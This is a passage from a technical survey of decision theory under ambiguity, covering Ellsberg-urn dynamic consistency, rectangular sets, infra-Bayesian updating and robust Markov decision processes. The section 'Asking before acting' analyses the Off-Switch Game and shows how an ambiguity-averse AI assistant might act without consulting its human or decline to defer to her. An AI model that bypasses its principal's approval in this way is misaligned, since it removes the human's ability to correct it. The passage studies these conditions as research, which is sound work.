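Bradley and Steele explain the loss by treating the set as a committee. Good's theorem applies to each member separately. The member with p = 0.7 would bet after the first report and take the 4 after the second, for an expected value of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5. No member expects less than 5 from learning if it will make the later choice itself. But the committee makes that choice, and under maximin it will take the 4 after either report. Knowing this, all the members agree that it is better not to learn.

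Other decision rules reduce the problem. Under maximality, the agent may either bet or take the 4 after hearing the witness, so it can't predict beforehand which it will do. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to. They recommend such permissive rules for that reason, and they note earlier work showing that no rule for sets does better. The worst-case rule also causes no trouble with some sets. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a class of sets for which an agent that updates every distribution still ranks more informative experiments above less informative ones.

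### Asking before acting

The value of information matters for one proposal for controlling AI systems. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. In a version of an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob thinks an expensive hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average. The paper compares this reasoning to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

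Neth objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that the theorem's assumptions may not hold for real systems. Designers might have good reasons to build agents with imprecise probabilities or an aversion to ambiguity. Such agents sometimes refuse information, so they may not want to learn what people prefer. Neth bases this on general results about information and doesn't work out a case with sets of probability models.

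Ambiguity alone wouldn't stop Rob from asking in the original game. There, Alice approves exactly when the booking is good for her, so asking gives at least as good a result as either alternative in every state, and therefore has at least as high a lower expectation. This argument fails when Rob doesn't know how far to trust her answer. Suppose the hotel is worth 10 to Alice if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't, with an even chance of each. Her answer matches her real preference with a probability that could be anything from 0.5 to 1. If Rob asks and hears "no", the worst case for booking is that her answer is perfectly reliable, so Rob doesn't book. Before Rob asks, though, the worst case for asking is that her answer is pure noise, which would make Rob give up half its bookings for no benefit. Asking therefore has a lower expectation of 1.25, compared with 2.5 for booking without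 asking, so a sophisticated Rob that follows maximin books the hotel without asking.

With a single prior, Rob would always be willing to listen to Alice, but might not let her decide. Neth gives an example in which Rob thinks the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. If Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, booking outright has a higher expected value than doing whatever she says. Listening to her still wouldn't lower Rob's expected value, because Rob could ignore her answer.

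Even Rob's willingness to listen depends on its certainty that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. Neth points out that if an agent that maximises expected value has any doubt, however small, that it will update by Bayes' rule, there is some decision in which it should turn down free evidence.

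## Can its plans be made consistent, and at what price?

In the two-step urn, the agent plans to bet on red, but after updating every distribution and reapplying the maximin rule, it bets on black instead. This lowers its guaranteed average from 6.67 to 3.33. Designers can prevent the switch by binding the agent to its first plan, enlarging its set of models or changing how it updates. Whether the plan and the later choice really conflict depends on what the agent expected to learn.

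### Binding the agent to its first plan

The simplest repair is to have the agent choose a whole policy at the start and follow it without re-evaluating its options. In the urn example, the agent bets on red as planned and still gets the guaranteed 6.67, without changing its original set of models or the maximin rule. It also has no reason to refuse free information.

The main drawback of making plans consistent is the extra computation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that an agent with one prior needs to work out its best action only for the situation that actually arises. Suppose an agent will receive 20 yes-or-no reports before making one decision. With one prior, it can read the reports, update and solve one problem. Under the maximin rule, the worst distribution for a policy depends on what the agent would do after every possible sequence of reports, so the agent may have to choose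 an action for each of the 2^20 (about a million) sequences before it reads the first report.

A fixed policy also doesn't cover events its designers left out. An agent that meets such an event has to plan again, and the reversal can recur.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, instead change the set to make it rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with any members' probabilities for what follows. Combining the worst cases chosen separately at each step then always gives a model in the set.

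The urn's set is not rectangular. Depending on the number of red balls, the probability of "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black given "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1 as well. In the original set these two numbers move in opposite directions, so that their product, the probability of black, is always 1/3. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to allow every pair:

P(black) = P(not yellow) × P(black | not yellow),

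which now ranges from 1/9 to 1. The top of that range takes the certainty that the ball is not yellow from an urn with 60 red balls, and the certainty that a ball which isn't yellow is black from an urn with 60 yellow balls. No urn fits both descriptions.

The plan to bet on red loses only if the ball is black, so its lower expectation falls from 6.67 to 0. The plan to bet on black loses only if the ball is red, and the probability of red still cannot exceed 2/3, so its lower expectation stays at 3.33. The agent now plans to bet on black and does so. It is consistent, but it no longer prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, which was the preference that motivated the set.

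A narrower set doesn't avoid the problem. Epstein and Schneider assume that each of the two unknown colours has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. The plan for red is initially valued at 6.67 and the plan for black at 5. After the enlargement, black can have a probability of up to 5/9, so the plan for red drops to 4.44 while the plan for black stays at 5. They acknowledge that consistency here comes "at the cost of reversing the ranking".

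In return, the agent gets a simple way to plan. Epstein and Schneider prove that, given some standard axioms, an agent that applies the maximin rule at every point is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. It can then work backwards from the end, using

V_t = reward now + β × min over m of E_m[V_{t+1}],

where β is a discount factor and m ranges over the possible probabilities for the next observation only. In the urn, the best bet after "not yellow" is black, worth 3.33. The worst probability of yellow is then 0, so the game as a whole is worth 3.33.

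A sophisticated agent with the original set foresees that it will switch to black, and it also bets on black. Enlarging the set therefore changes the agent's initial valuation to match what it was going to do anyway, but does not improve its behaviour in this game.

Epstein and Schneider distinguish between the models an agent considers possible and the set it uses to choose. On this view, the agent can still know that the urn holds 30 black balls, and the larger set only builds backward planning into its preferences. This answers the objection that the agent has forgotten a fact, but the agent's floor of 0 for red then matches no urn it believes could exist. The floor is still valid, because a larger set can only lower it, but it is too low to be a useful guide.

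The same thing happens when the agent's set is defined by a limit on total error, such as every model within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of a reference model over the whole plan. A model in this set can use the full allowance at one step or spread it over several. The smallest rectangular set that contains these models also includes models that use the full allowance at every step.

In other problems, a rectangular set is the natural one. Epstein and Schneider describe a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step, where the agent knows only that the probability of moving up is in some interval, say 0.4 to 0.6. If that probability can vary independently from step to step, a bet that pays 10 on "up, then down" has a lower expectation of 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.60, and the set doesn't need to be enlarged. If the probability is unknown but the same at both steps, the lower expectation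 is 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.40, and an agent that uses the rectangular set understates it by 0.80.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will observe. The urn's original set is rectangular for an agent that will learn whether the ball is black, because every model in the set gives black a probability of 1/3 and the models differ only in how the other 60 balls are split between red and yellow. The set isn't rectangular only when the agent will instead learn whether the ball is yellow, or whether it is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't cover some kinds of evidence and leave out others that are just as ordinary. This is also a practical problem for a machine that chooses its own observations, since a set built for one sensor may lead it to reverse its plans when it uses another.

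### Updates that keep the plan

A third approach keeps the initial set and changes the update rule. For example, an agent might evaluate its remaining options as if the excluded event would have produced some fixed outcome. Wang (2003) summarises a result by Gilboa and Schmeidler for agents that use a close relative of the maximin rule. Such an agent keeps the same kind of preferences after this sort of update only if it assumes that the excluded event would have produced either the best or the worst possible outcome.

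Neither assumption works for both versions of the urn. If an agent always assumes that yellow would have paid 10, it bets on red, which is the right plan when yellow does pay 10 and the wrong one when yellow pays nothing. If it always assumes that yellow would have paid nothing, it bets on black, which is right only when yellow pays nothing. Maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence its highest probability, has the same problem. After "not yellow" it keeps only the urn with 60 red balls, so the agent bets on red in both versions.

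In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) let the update depend on the decision. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, chosen to keep the initial plan optimal. In the urn where yellow pays 10, the most inclusive of their rules keeps the distributions with at least 30 red balls. The probability of red after "not yellow" then lies between 1/2 and 2/3. The lower expectation is 5 for red and 3.33 for black, so the agent bets on red as planned. If yellow pays nothing, the rule keeps the distributions with at most 30 red balls, and the agent bets on black as planned.

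Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion, because the agent draws opposite conclusions about the red balls from identical evidence. Siniscalchi, who defends ambiguity against them on other points, has a similar worry. In his example, the urn has 30 black balls and at most 30 red ones. If yellow pays, betting on red ties for the best plan, and an agent that has chosen it must discard every distribution except the one with exactly 30 red balls. If yellow pays nothing, the agent keeps them all. The same announcement therefore removes all ambiguity about the next bet when yellow pays and none when it doesn't, although ambiguity is supposed to reflect the agent's information.

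The update must depend on the menu as well as on the plan. Suppose that, after "not yellow", the agent may also take a sure 5.50. This doesn't change the best initial plan in either version. But to stay with black, the agent must now keep only distributions that make black at least 55% likely, and to stay with red, only those that make black at most 45% likely. Hanany and Klibanoff, who use a similar example, prove that no rule of this type can keep the agent to its plans if the rule ignores the menu. They also prove that no such rule preserves the agent's whole ranking of the alternatives, so these rules can preserve only the chosen plan.

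Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that the rule offers little guidance, since the agent has to find its plan first and then select beliefs that fit it. Computing those beliefs is easier than finding the plan. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms that they describe as concise and easy to implement.

### The infra-Bayesian update

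Infra-Bayesianism keeps every distribution and adds a number to each. As Aryal and colleagues set it out, the agent's set contains pairs (m, b), where m is a measure, meaning a set of weights that need not add up to 1, and b is an offset. The value of a plan f under a pair is

m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum of the plan's payoffs multiplied by their weights. The agent judges a plan by the lowest value that any pair gives it. At the start, each m is an ordinary probability distribution and each b is 0.

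When the agent observes an event L, each pair becomes

(m restricted to L, b + the value under m of the branches outside L).

The agent therefore deletes the excluded branches from the measure but carries their value forward in the offset. In the urn, L is "not yellow", and the offset is 10 × P(yellow). Only the two corners of the set matter:

| Urn | Weight on black | Weight on red | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
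|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No red balls | 1/3 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 10 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

The lowest value is 6.67 for red and 3.33 for black, the same as before the draw, so the agent bets on red as planned. If yellow had paid nothing, both offsets would be 0. The lowest values would be 0 for red and 3.33 for black, so the agent would bet on black, also as planned.

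The agent then rescales its pairs so that a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. Rescaling shifts and stretches every option's value in the same way, so it cannot change which option is best. With a single distribution and no ambiguity, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

This update preserves the agent's ranking of its remaining options, which Hanany and Klibanoff's rules can't do. Their impossibility results apply to agents that still use the maximin rule with an ordinary set of probability distributions after updating. The results don't apply to the infra-Bayesian agent because its offsets differ from one pair to another.

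The offsets can also make the agent change its bet because of a bonus it would receive either way. Suppose the agent gets an extra 10 whenever the ball is not yellow, while a yellow ball still pays 10 on either bet. Betting on black now pays 20 on a black ball and 10 on any other, which is worth 13.33 whatever the urn contains. Betting on red is worth only 10 if there are no red balls, so the agent switches to black. An agent that updated each distribution and reapplied the maximin rule would ignore the bonus.

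The update itself takes little computation when the set has few corners. It is linear, so it creates no new corners, and Aryal and colleagues' program stores and updates only the corners. Each offset summarizes the excluded branches in one number, so the agent doesn't have to store a complete policy. But the agent must know what those branches were worth. In the urn, a yellow ball pays 10. If the agent had further choices to make after a yellow ball, the offset would depend on those choices, so the agent would need at least that part of its policy in advance.

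### Should outcomes that did not happen matter?

Under commitment, Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, and the infra-Bayesian update, the agent's bet depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, even after yellow has been ruled out and the hedge that made red attractive is gone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine asking such an agent, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?"

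One answer is that the payoff for yellow affects how good the policy is. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the agent, and each draws a ball from the same urn and puts it back. If every copy that doesn't draw yellow bets on red, all 1,000 copies win about 6.67 each on average, whatever the urn contains. If those copies bet on black instead, the average can be as low as 3.33. If the urn has no red balls, a copy that bets on red is certain to lose, but about two-thirds of the other copies will have drawn yellow, and the company collects their winnings.

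The answer is less convincing for a single agent that faces the urn once. It has learned that neither it nor any other copy will receive the payoff for yellow. From then on, betting on black guarantees an average of 3.33 and betting on red guarantees nothing.

Any agent that makes Ellsberg's choices must therefore have this dependence to be consistent, and whether it is a defect depends on which guarantee the designers want. If they want the highest floor for a policy as judged before deployment, the agent has to take account of outcomes that it later rules out. Operators who want the highest floor from the present moment onward should not use such an agent, because it may knowingly give up that floor to keep to its original plan. The agent is also harder to audit, because two agents with the same evidence and options can act differently if their offsets differ, so an inspector needs to know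 the offsets too.

### What the agent expected to learn

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict comes from a mistake in how theorists describe the problem. A plan covers the situations an agent thinks may arise. The usual argument assumes that when the agent first compares its plans, it expects to learn only whether the ball is yellow. An agent that has only heard a description of the urn might expect other announcements, or none.

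Suppose the agent thinks it may hear "yellow", "not yellow" or nothing at all. In the urn's terms, one of Hill's examples gives silence a probability of 2/3 and "yellow" a probability between 1/12 and 1/6. If the agent hears nothing, it will prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, by 6.67 to 3.33. If it hears "not yellow", it will prefer black to red, by 3.33 to 0. Weighing the three cases together, with the worst probability for "yellow", gives

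- **red-or-yellow:** 2/3 × 6.67 + 1/12 × 10 + 1/4 × 0 = 5.28
- **black-or-yellow:** 2/3 × 3.33 + 1/12 × 10 + 1/4 × 3.33 = 3.89

So the agent starts out preferring red-or-yellow, as people commonly do with Ellsberg's urn, but prefers black if it hears "not yellow". Hill sees no inconsistency in this. He defines dynamic consistency as requiring the agent to prefer an option now if it would prefer that option in every situation it expects might arise. Here its preference would differ between situations, so it may prefer either option now.

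This is a good reply to anyone who infers irrationality from Ellsberg's choices alone. It helps less with the two-step urn, where the agent knows exactly what it will be told. Hill proves that such an agent must have a rectangular set if it is consistent in his sense. If its set isn't rectangular, he concludes that the agent and the theorist probably have different decision trees in mind, and that the theorist should recheck the model. But a machine's designers may have specified both the 30 black balls and the sensor that detects yellow. Rechecking the model would then change nothing, and the agent would still have to give up one of its commitments.

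Hill applies the same idea to the refusal of free information. Choosing to learn something changes what an agent expects to know later, so he lets the agent hold one set if it accepts an offer of information and another if it declines. He proves that the offer has non-negative value for every menu if and only if the set for accepting lies inside the set for declining. Suppose an agent already expects to learn whether the ball is black, and someone offers to tell it whether the ball is yellow. If it will get both answers, it will know the colour, and it has no reason to refuse. If the new answer replaces the old one, the agent may refuse, but then the information was not free, because accepting it meant giving up the answer about black.

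That account has a serious drawback in the two-step urn. An agent that declines to learn whether the ball is yellow keeps the original set, in which black always has a probability of 1/3. If it accepts, its new set must be rectangular, and for the offer to be safe on every menu, the new set must also lie inside the original one. Every probability of "not yellow" in the new set, multiplied by every probability of black given "not yellow", must then equal 1/3. This requires each to have a single value, so the set must shrink to one distribution. The agent would have to settle on an exact number of red balls, with no evidence for that number, just because it accepted the offer. If it adopts a wider rectangular set instead, it gives up the known probability of black and will refuse the information on some menus.

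### The repairs compared

The guaranteed averages below use the urn's original set and assume that yellow pays 10.

| Repair | Bet after "not yellow" and guaranteed average | What it keeps | What it gives up | What the agent must compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Red, 6.67 | The original set and the whole plan | Choosing only by what can still happen | A full policy before it acts |
| Smallest rectangular set | Black, 3.33 | Consistency, and choosing only by what can still happen | The known probability of black and the preference for red-or-yellow | One worst case per step, working backwards |
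| Hanany and Klibanoff's updates | Red, 6.67 | The chosen plan | Distributions that the evidence has not ruled out, and independence from the menu | The initial plan, then which distributions to keep |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Red, 6.67 | The original ranking of everything the agent can still do | Choosing only by what can still happen | A measure and an offset for each corner, including the value of excluded branches |
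| Hill's approach | Black, 3.33, with the smallest rectangular set | Consistency across the situations the agent expects | Either the known probability of black or all ambiguity about the urn | A list of everything the agent might learn, and its set after each |

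## What has been learned from robust Markov decision processes?

The urn agent had to discard a fact it knew to make its set of models rectangular, but it could then plan backwards, one step at a time. Operations researchers and engineers have mostly accepted this trade-off because their problems can have hundreds of states and no final step, so an agent cannot list every policy and check each one against every model.

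### A game against nature

In a robust MDP, the agent knows the states, actions and rewards but not the exact transition probabilities. For each state s and action a, it has a set P(s,a) of possible distributions over the next state. The agent picks a policy, and nature then picks the distributions from these sets that make the policy do worst. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. Thirty years later, Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gave the theory its modern form. Nilim and El Ghaoui, who were working on aircraft routing, reached much the same equation separately, and both papers appeared in journals in 2005. The robust Bellman equation is

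V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of Σ_s' p(s') [r(s,a,s') + γ V(s')].

Here r is the reward for a step, and s' is the next state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. V(s) is the highest total discounted reward that the agent can guarantee from state s. An ordinary MDP has the same equation without the minimum, because it has only one p. Iyengar proved that the equation gives the true guaranteed value when the set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action never restricts its later choices.

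Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 runs a machine. At each step, it can run the machine cautiously for a reward of 1, without risk of breaking it, or boldly for a reward of 2, after which the machine breaks with probability q. A broken machine yields no further reward. The agent knows only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.2.

Running cautiously forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The value of running boldly forever satisfies V = 2 + 0.9(1 − q)V, so

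V = 2 / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

| True q | Value of cautious | Value of bold | Loss from being cautious | Loss from being bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 13.79 | 3.79 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7.14 | 0 | 2.86 |

A planner that uses the single estimate q = 0.1 chooses the bold option, and a robust planner chooses the cautious one. The two options are equally good at q = 1/9, so the bold choice is worse if the estimate is too low by more than about 1.1 percentage points. But the cautious option can lose as much as 3.79 relative to the better choice, while the bold option can lose at most 2.86, so an agent that used minimax regret would choose the bold option. The maximin rule guarantees only that the robust planner's choice has the higher worst-case value.

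### Value iteration

To solve the equation, an agent can start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as its new guess, and repeat. This is value iteration. For the machine, nature always chooses q = 0.2, because a breakdown can only hurt, so each round computes

new V = max(1 + 0.9V, 2 + 0.72V).

Starting from 0, the first five rounds give 2, 3.44, 4.48, 5.22 and 5.76, and bold is the better option each time. In the sixth round, cautious gives 6.18 and bold gives 6.15. Cautious stays ahead from then on, and V climbs towards 10. The figure after each round is the guaranteed value with that many steps left. Even a robust planner should therefore be bold when it has five steps or fewer to go, because it has too little future reward left to protect.

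The method converges because each round shrinks the error. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For any action and any distribution, the discounted value of the next state then differs by at most γd. Taking the minimum over distributions and the maximum over actions cannot widen that gap. The update leaves the true V unchanged, so each round reduces a guess's largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9 and a first error of 10, the error is below 0.01 after 66 rounds. With γ = 0.99, the same thousandfold reduction takes 688 rounds.

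*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also bounds the loss from acting on an imperfect estimate of V. If the estimate is within ε of V in every state, the policy that looks best under it falls short of the best guarantee by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), or 18ε when γ = 0.9.

The same argument shows that value iteration converges even when the set is not rectangular. But it then converges to the floor for a larger, rectangular set, because the update uses the worst-case probabilities for each state separately, even if the original set doesn't allow that combination. An agent could therefore get a floor that is far too low even though the algorithm converged.

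### Which probabilities can vary together

Researchers classify sets of transition probabilities by how freely the probabilities can vary across states and actions. In 2013, Wiesemann and his co-authors introduced the term "s-rectangular" for sets in which the probabilities can be linked across actions in the same state but not across states.

| Set | What nature can choose separately | Policy that achieves the best guarantee | Difficulty |
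|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | The distribution for every state and action | One fixed action in each state | One minimisation per action in each update |
| s-rectangular and convex | The distributions for every state | Fixed odds over actions in each state | One max-min problem per state in each update |
| Coupled | Little or nothing | May depend on the whole history | NP-hard in general |

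The machine's set is (s,a)-rectangular. A junction with two doors can illustrate an s-rectangular set. The doors lead to two rooms, one with a reward of 1 and one empty, and both rooms lead back to the junction. The left door leads to the reward with probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes the same door is guaranteed a return of only 0. If it chooses a door by tossing a fair coin at every visit, it finds the reward half the time whatever p is, which gives an expected discounted return of 2.37 with γ = 0.9. If the set were (s,a)-rectangular, the two doors' probabilities could vary separately, so both doors could lead to the empty room and no policy could guarantee any reward.

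The best odds for randomising can be uneven. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent should take one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, which a computer can only approximate. Grand-Clément also notes that in health care it would be hard to explain a treatment that depends partly on a random number.

Coupled sets arise when one unknown quantity affects several states. Another of Grand-Clément's examples, simplified here, has two rooms and one unknown probability p. In room A, the agent receives 1 with probability 1 − p. In room B, it can accept or decline a bet that wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise. An agent that knows it will start in B should decline, because p might be 0.

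Now suppose the agent is equally likely to start in A or B. Always declining in B and always accepting there both have a worst-case average of 0. If the agent always declines, it gets nothing in either room when p is 1, and if it always accepts, the loss in B cancels the gain in A when p is 0. But if the agent tosses a coin in B to decide whether to accept, its average is 0.25 for every p. The best behaviour in B therefore depends on whether the agent might have started in A. Once the agent is in B, the coin toss has a worst case of −0.5 and declining has a worst case of 0, so an agent that re-evaluated would drop its plan, as in the two-step urn.

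Grand-Clément proves that if a closed convex set of transition probabilities is not s-rectangular, then for some rewards and discount factor, no single policy is best for every starting distribution. A set that links states may still have such a policy for particular rewards, so designers who know the task can sometimes keep those links.

### Fixed and changing nature

Rectangularity lets nature choose a new distribution each time the agent returns to a state. That seems wrong for the machine, whose chance of breaking is presumably the same from step to step. Iyengar proved that if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, a stationary policy, which responds to a state in the same way at every visit, has the same worst-case value whether nature has to keep its first choice or can change it. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP with distributions as its actions, and in an ordinary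 MDP some stationary policy is optimal.

An agent with memory could try to learn what a fixed nature has chosen. Iyengar remarks that stationary policies are not optimal against a fixed nature and that a learning policy should replace them. Whether this is right depends on what "optimal" means. Grand-Clément shows that with an (s,a)-rectangular set, no learning policy has a higher guarantee than the best stationary one. In the interval bandit, for example, the worst fixed probabilities are 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, and an agent that learned them exactly could earn at most 0.4 per pull. But a learner would earn more than the robust planner if the first arm turned out to be better.

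Learning can raise the guarantee itself when the set is not convex. Suppose p at the junction is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The agent can toss a coin on its first visit, see where the door leads, and pick the room with the reward every time after that. This policy is worth 4.29, compared with 2.37 for tossing a coin at every visit. If p can also take the values in between, the worst case is p = 0.5. The agent then has nothing useful to learn, and the best guarantee falls to 2.37.

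A set of models can be made convex in two ways, which differ in what they let the agent learn. Suppose the reward is always behind the left door in one world and always behind the right door in another. A convex credal set over whole worlds that contains both must also contain an even chance of each, and the agent can find out which world it is in by trying one door. A convex set of transition probabilities also contains a world where the reward is placed behind a random door at every visit, so the agent can't use one visit to predict the next. Designers who adopt the second kind of set because their algorithms need it may remove the agent's reason to learn.

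Iyengar suggests choosing between a fixed and a changing nature by how quickly conditions change. A changing nature suits road traffic, because a driver who returns to a junction after an hour may well find different delays. A fixed nature may be the better model for a data network, where a packet can pass through the same node again before conditions change.

### What the computation costs

Most of the extra work in a robust update is finding the worst distribution, which is easy for many common sets. An L∞ set lets each transition probability differ from its estimate by at most some margin. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a margin of 0.1. The worst distribution shifts 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value from 6.8 to 5.8. With more states, an algorithm sorts them by value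 and moves probability from the top of the list to the bottom until it reaches the limits. For sets that cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an estimate, Iyengar reduces the minimisation to a search over one number.

In Iyengar's timings on random problems with 500 states, robust and ordinary value iteration both took roughly 150 rounds, but the robust version took a little under twice as long. With 2,000 states, it took almost five times as long, 650 seconds compared with 136.

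Value iteration only approximates the answer. To find it exactly, an agent can use policy iteration, which alternates between computing the worst-case value of the current policy and switching to actions that look better under those values. Until recently, it was unclear whether policy iteration was always fast for L∞ sets. A 2021 paper had claimed a polynomial bound on its running time by translating the problem into a two-player game, but the translation needs a separate move for every corner of the set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially.

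Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*, settled the question for (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets and a fixed discount factor. They proved that the number of arithmetic steps policy iteration needs is at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. The theorem does not guarantee the same speed as agents look further ahead, because that requires moving the discount factor closer to 1.

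With s-rectangular sets, the agent has to solve jointly for the best probabilities of its actions and nature's response to them. For a broad class of these sets, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces this problem to a small number of simpler ones, each of which involves finding the point in a set nearest to a given point.

These methods can fail on coupled sets even when the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément proves this using a map of places joined by one-way roads. The agent earns 1 whenever it is at its starting place. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each place must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities on the roads into it. The agent earns least if nature can send it through every other place exactly once before it returns. Computing the worst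 case therefore reveals whether such a round trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. The worst case can't be computed one state at a time because the constraint links the probabilities in different states.

NP-hardness concerns the worst problems of a given size, so it doesn't rule out useful methods for particular coupled sets. Grand-Clément's notes cover several, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many states' probabilities can differ from their estimates. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an estimated failure probability of 0.1 that could be as high as 0.2. A rectangular set allows all ten probabilities to be 0.2, so the plan's worst-case chance of success is 11%. If at most two can exceed 0.1, the worst-case chance is 28%.

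### Sets built from data

The size of the set of models usually affects the agent's behaviour more than the choice of algorithm does. Much like Löhr and colleagues, Iyengar builds the set from every distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies, and sets that limit to reach a chosen confidence level.

Suppose the designers have records of 100 bold steps on similar machines, with 10 breakdowns. At 95% confidence, Iyengar's formula gives a range for q from about 0.05 to 0.16. Bold running is then worth about 8.1 in the worst case, so the agent is cautious. If breakdowns continued at the same rate, the designers would need records of about 2,900 steps before the top of the range fell below 0.111 and the robust planner became bold. A planner that used the observed frequency would have been bold from the start, which would have been the right choice if the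 true rate was 0.1.

With many states, the standard sets become much larger. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, examine sets that limit the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. The usual limit for S states, A actions, n observations of each state and action, and an error probability of δ is

√((2/n) ln(S A 2^S / δ)).

For 20 states, two actions, 100 observations of each state-action pair and δ = 0.05, the L1 radius of the uncertainty set is 0.64. The worst-case model can then shift almost a third of the probability from good next states to bad ones, for every state and action at once.

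Petrik and Russell argue that such sets are larger than necessary, because a confidence region makes the floor valid for every policy at once, though the agent will follow only one. They tested two alternatives that start from a Bayesian prior over transition probabilities. One uses the smallest region around the average estimate that has enough posterior probability. The other, called RSVF, looks for a set just large enough to make the floor valid for the policy the agent will actually use. It solves the robust MDP, checks whether the floor is valid for the resulting policy, adjusts the set if it isn't, and repeats.

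In the simplest test of RSVF, one action led to five possible states worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets of each size. At 95% confidence, a floor should be too high about 5% of the time. The floors from the standard sets and the Bayesian regions were never too high, so those sets and regions were larger than necessary. RSVF's floors were too high in 5% of cases, as intended, and were closer to the true value than those of any other method with a guarantee. The average estimate was closer still but gave no meaningful protection.

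A second single-action test, an inventory problem with a more informative prior, gave almost the same error rates. Two further tests used full MDPs, including a pest-control problem with 20 population levels in which a manager decides at each step whether to apply a treatment. RSVF again gave the tightest floors in both, but even RSVF was too cautious, since no robust method's floor was ever too high. Rectangularity probably contributes to this caution, because estimation errors in different states are rarely all unfavorable at once.

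These results show how close each guaranteed return came to the best achievable return. A tighter guarantee does not necessarily mean a better policy. In the single-action tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the prior that their methods used. This gave the Bayesian sets an advantage that designers can't count on when they lack grounds for a prior. A smaller set built from a bad prior could leave out the true probabilities.

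### How robust policies perform

Iyengar compared the performance of robust and ordinary policies in problems where an agent watches a changing state and decides when to stop. The transition probabilities and rewards were random, with 100 or 200 states and a time limit of 10 or 20 steps. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities were exactly right. In the worst case, its value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, which would explain how the robust policy could gain so much in the worst case and lose so little when the estimates were right.

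This is an attractive trade, but the evidence for it is three simulation runs that Iyengar describes as preliminary. The worst case also came from the set that the robust policy was designed for, so that policy could not have lost the comparison. Neither Iyengar nor Petrik and Russell changed anything outside the set, which an experimenter would have to do to learn how often robust policies beat ordinary ones under shifts that nobody planned for.

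The machine example shows why the answer could go either way. If the reward for bold running unexpectedly falls from 2 to 1.5, bold running is worth only 7.89 at q = 0.1, so the cautious planner is better off, although its designers never considered a change in rewards. Suppose instead that rewards stay the same, but at every step a power failure has a 0.1 probability of shutting the machine down for good, however the agent runs it. Cautious running is then worth 5.26, while bold running is worth 7.38 at q = 0.1 and still 5.68 at q = 0.2. Caution helps only by protecting future rewards, and the power failures make those rewards less likely to arrive.

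If the designers had foreseen the power failures and allowed for a probability from 0 to 0.1, the robust planner would have compared 5.26 with 5.68 and chosen to be bold. Adding a danger to the set can therefore make a worst-case planner take more risks with the machine.

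## What changes when the agent cannot see the full state?

The robust planner in the machine example always knew whether its machine still worked. Many agents have to infer such facts from sensors or reports. In a robust POMDP, the agent receives only partial information about the state and knows only that the transition probabilities lie in a given set.

### A belief that the agent cannot compute

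In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can plan from its belief alone, meaning its current distribution over the hidden states. This stops working when the transition probabilities form a set. Suppose a machine starts out sound and each bold step wears it out with probability q. The agent can't see the wear, but after each step an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is worn and 0.1 if it is sound. After one bold step and one alarm,

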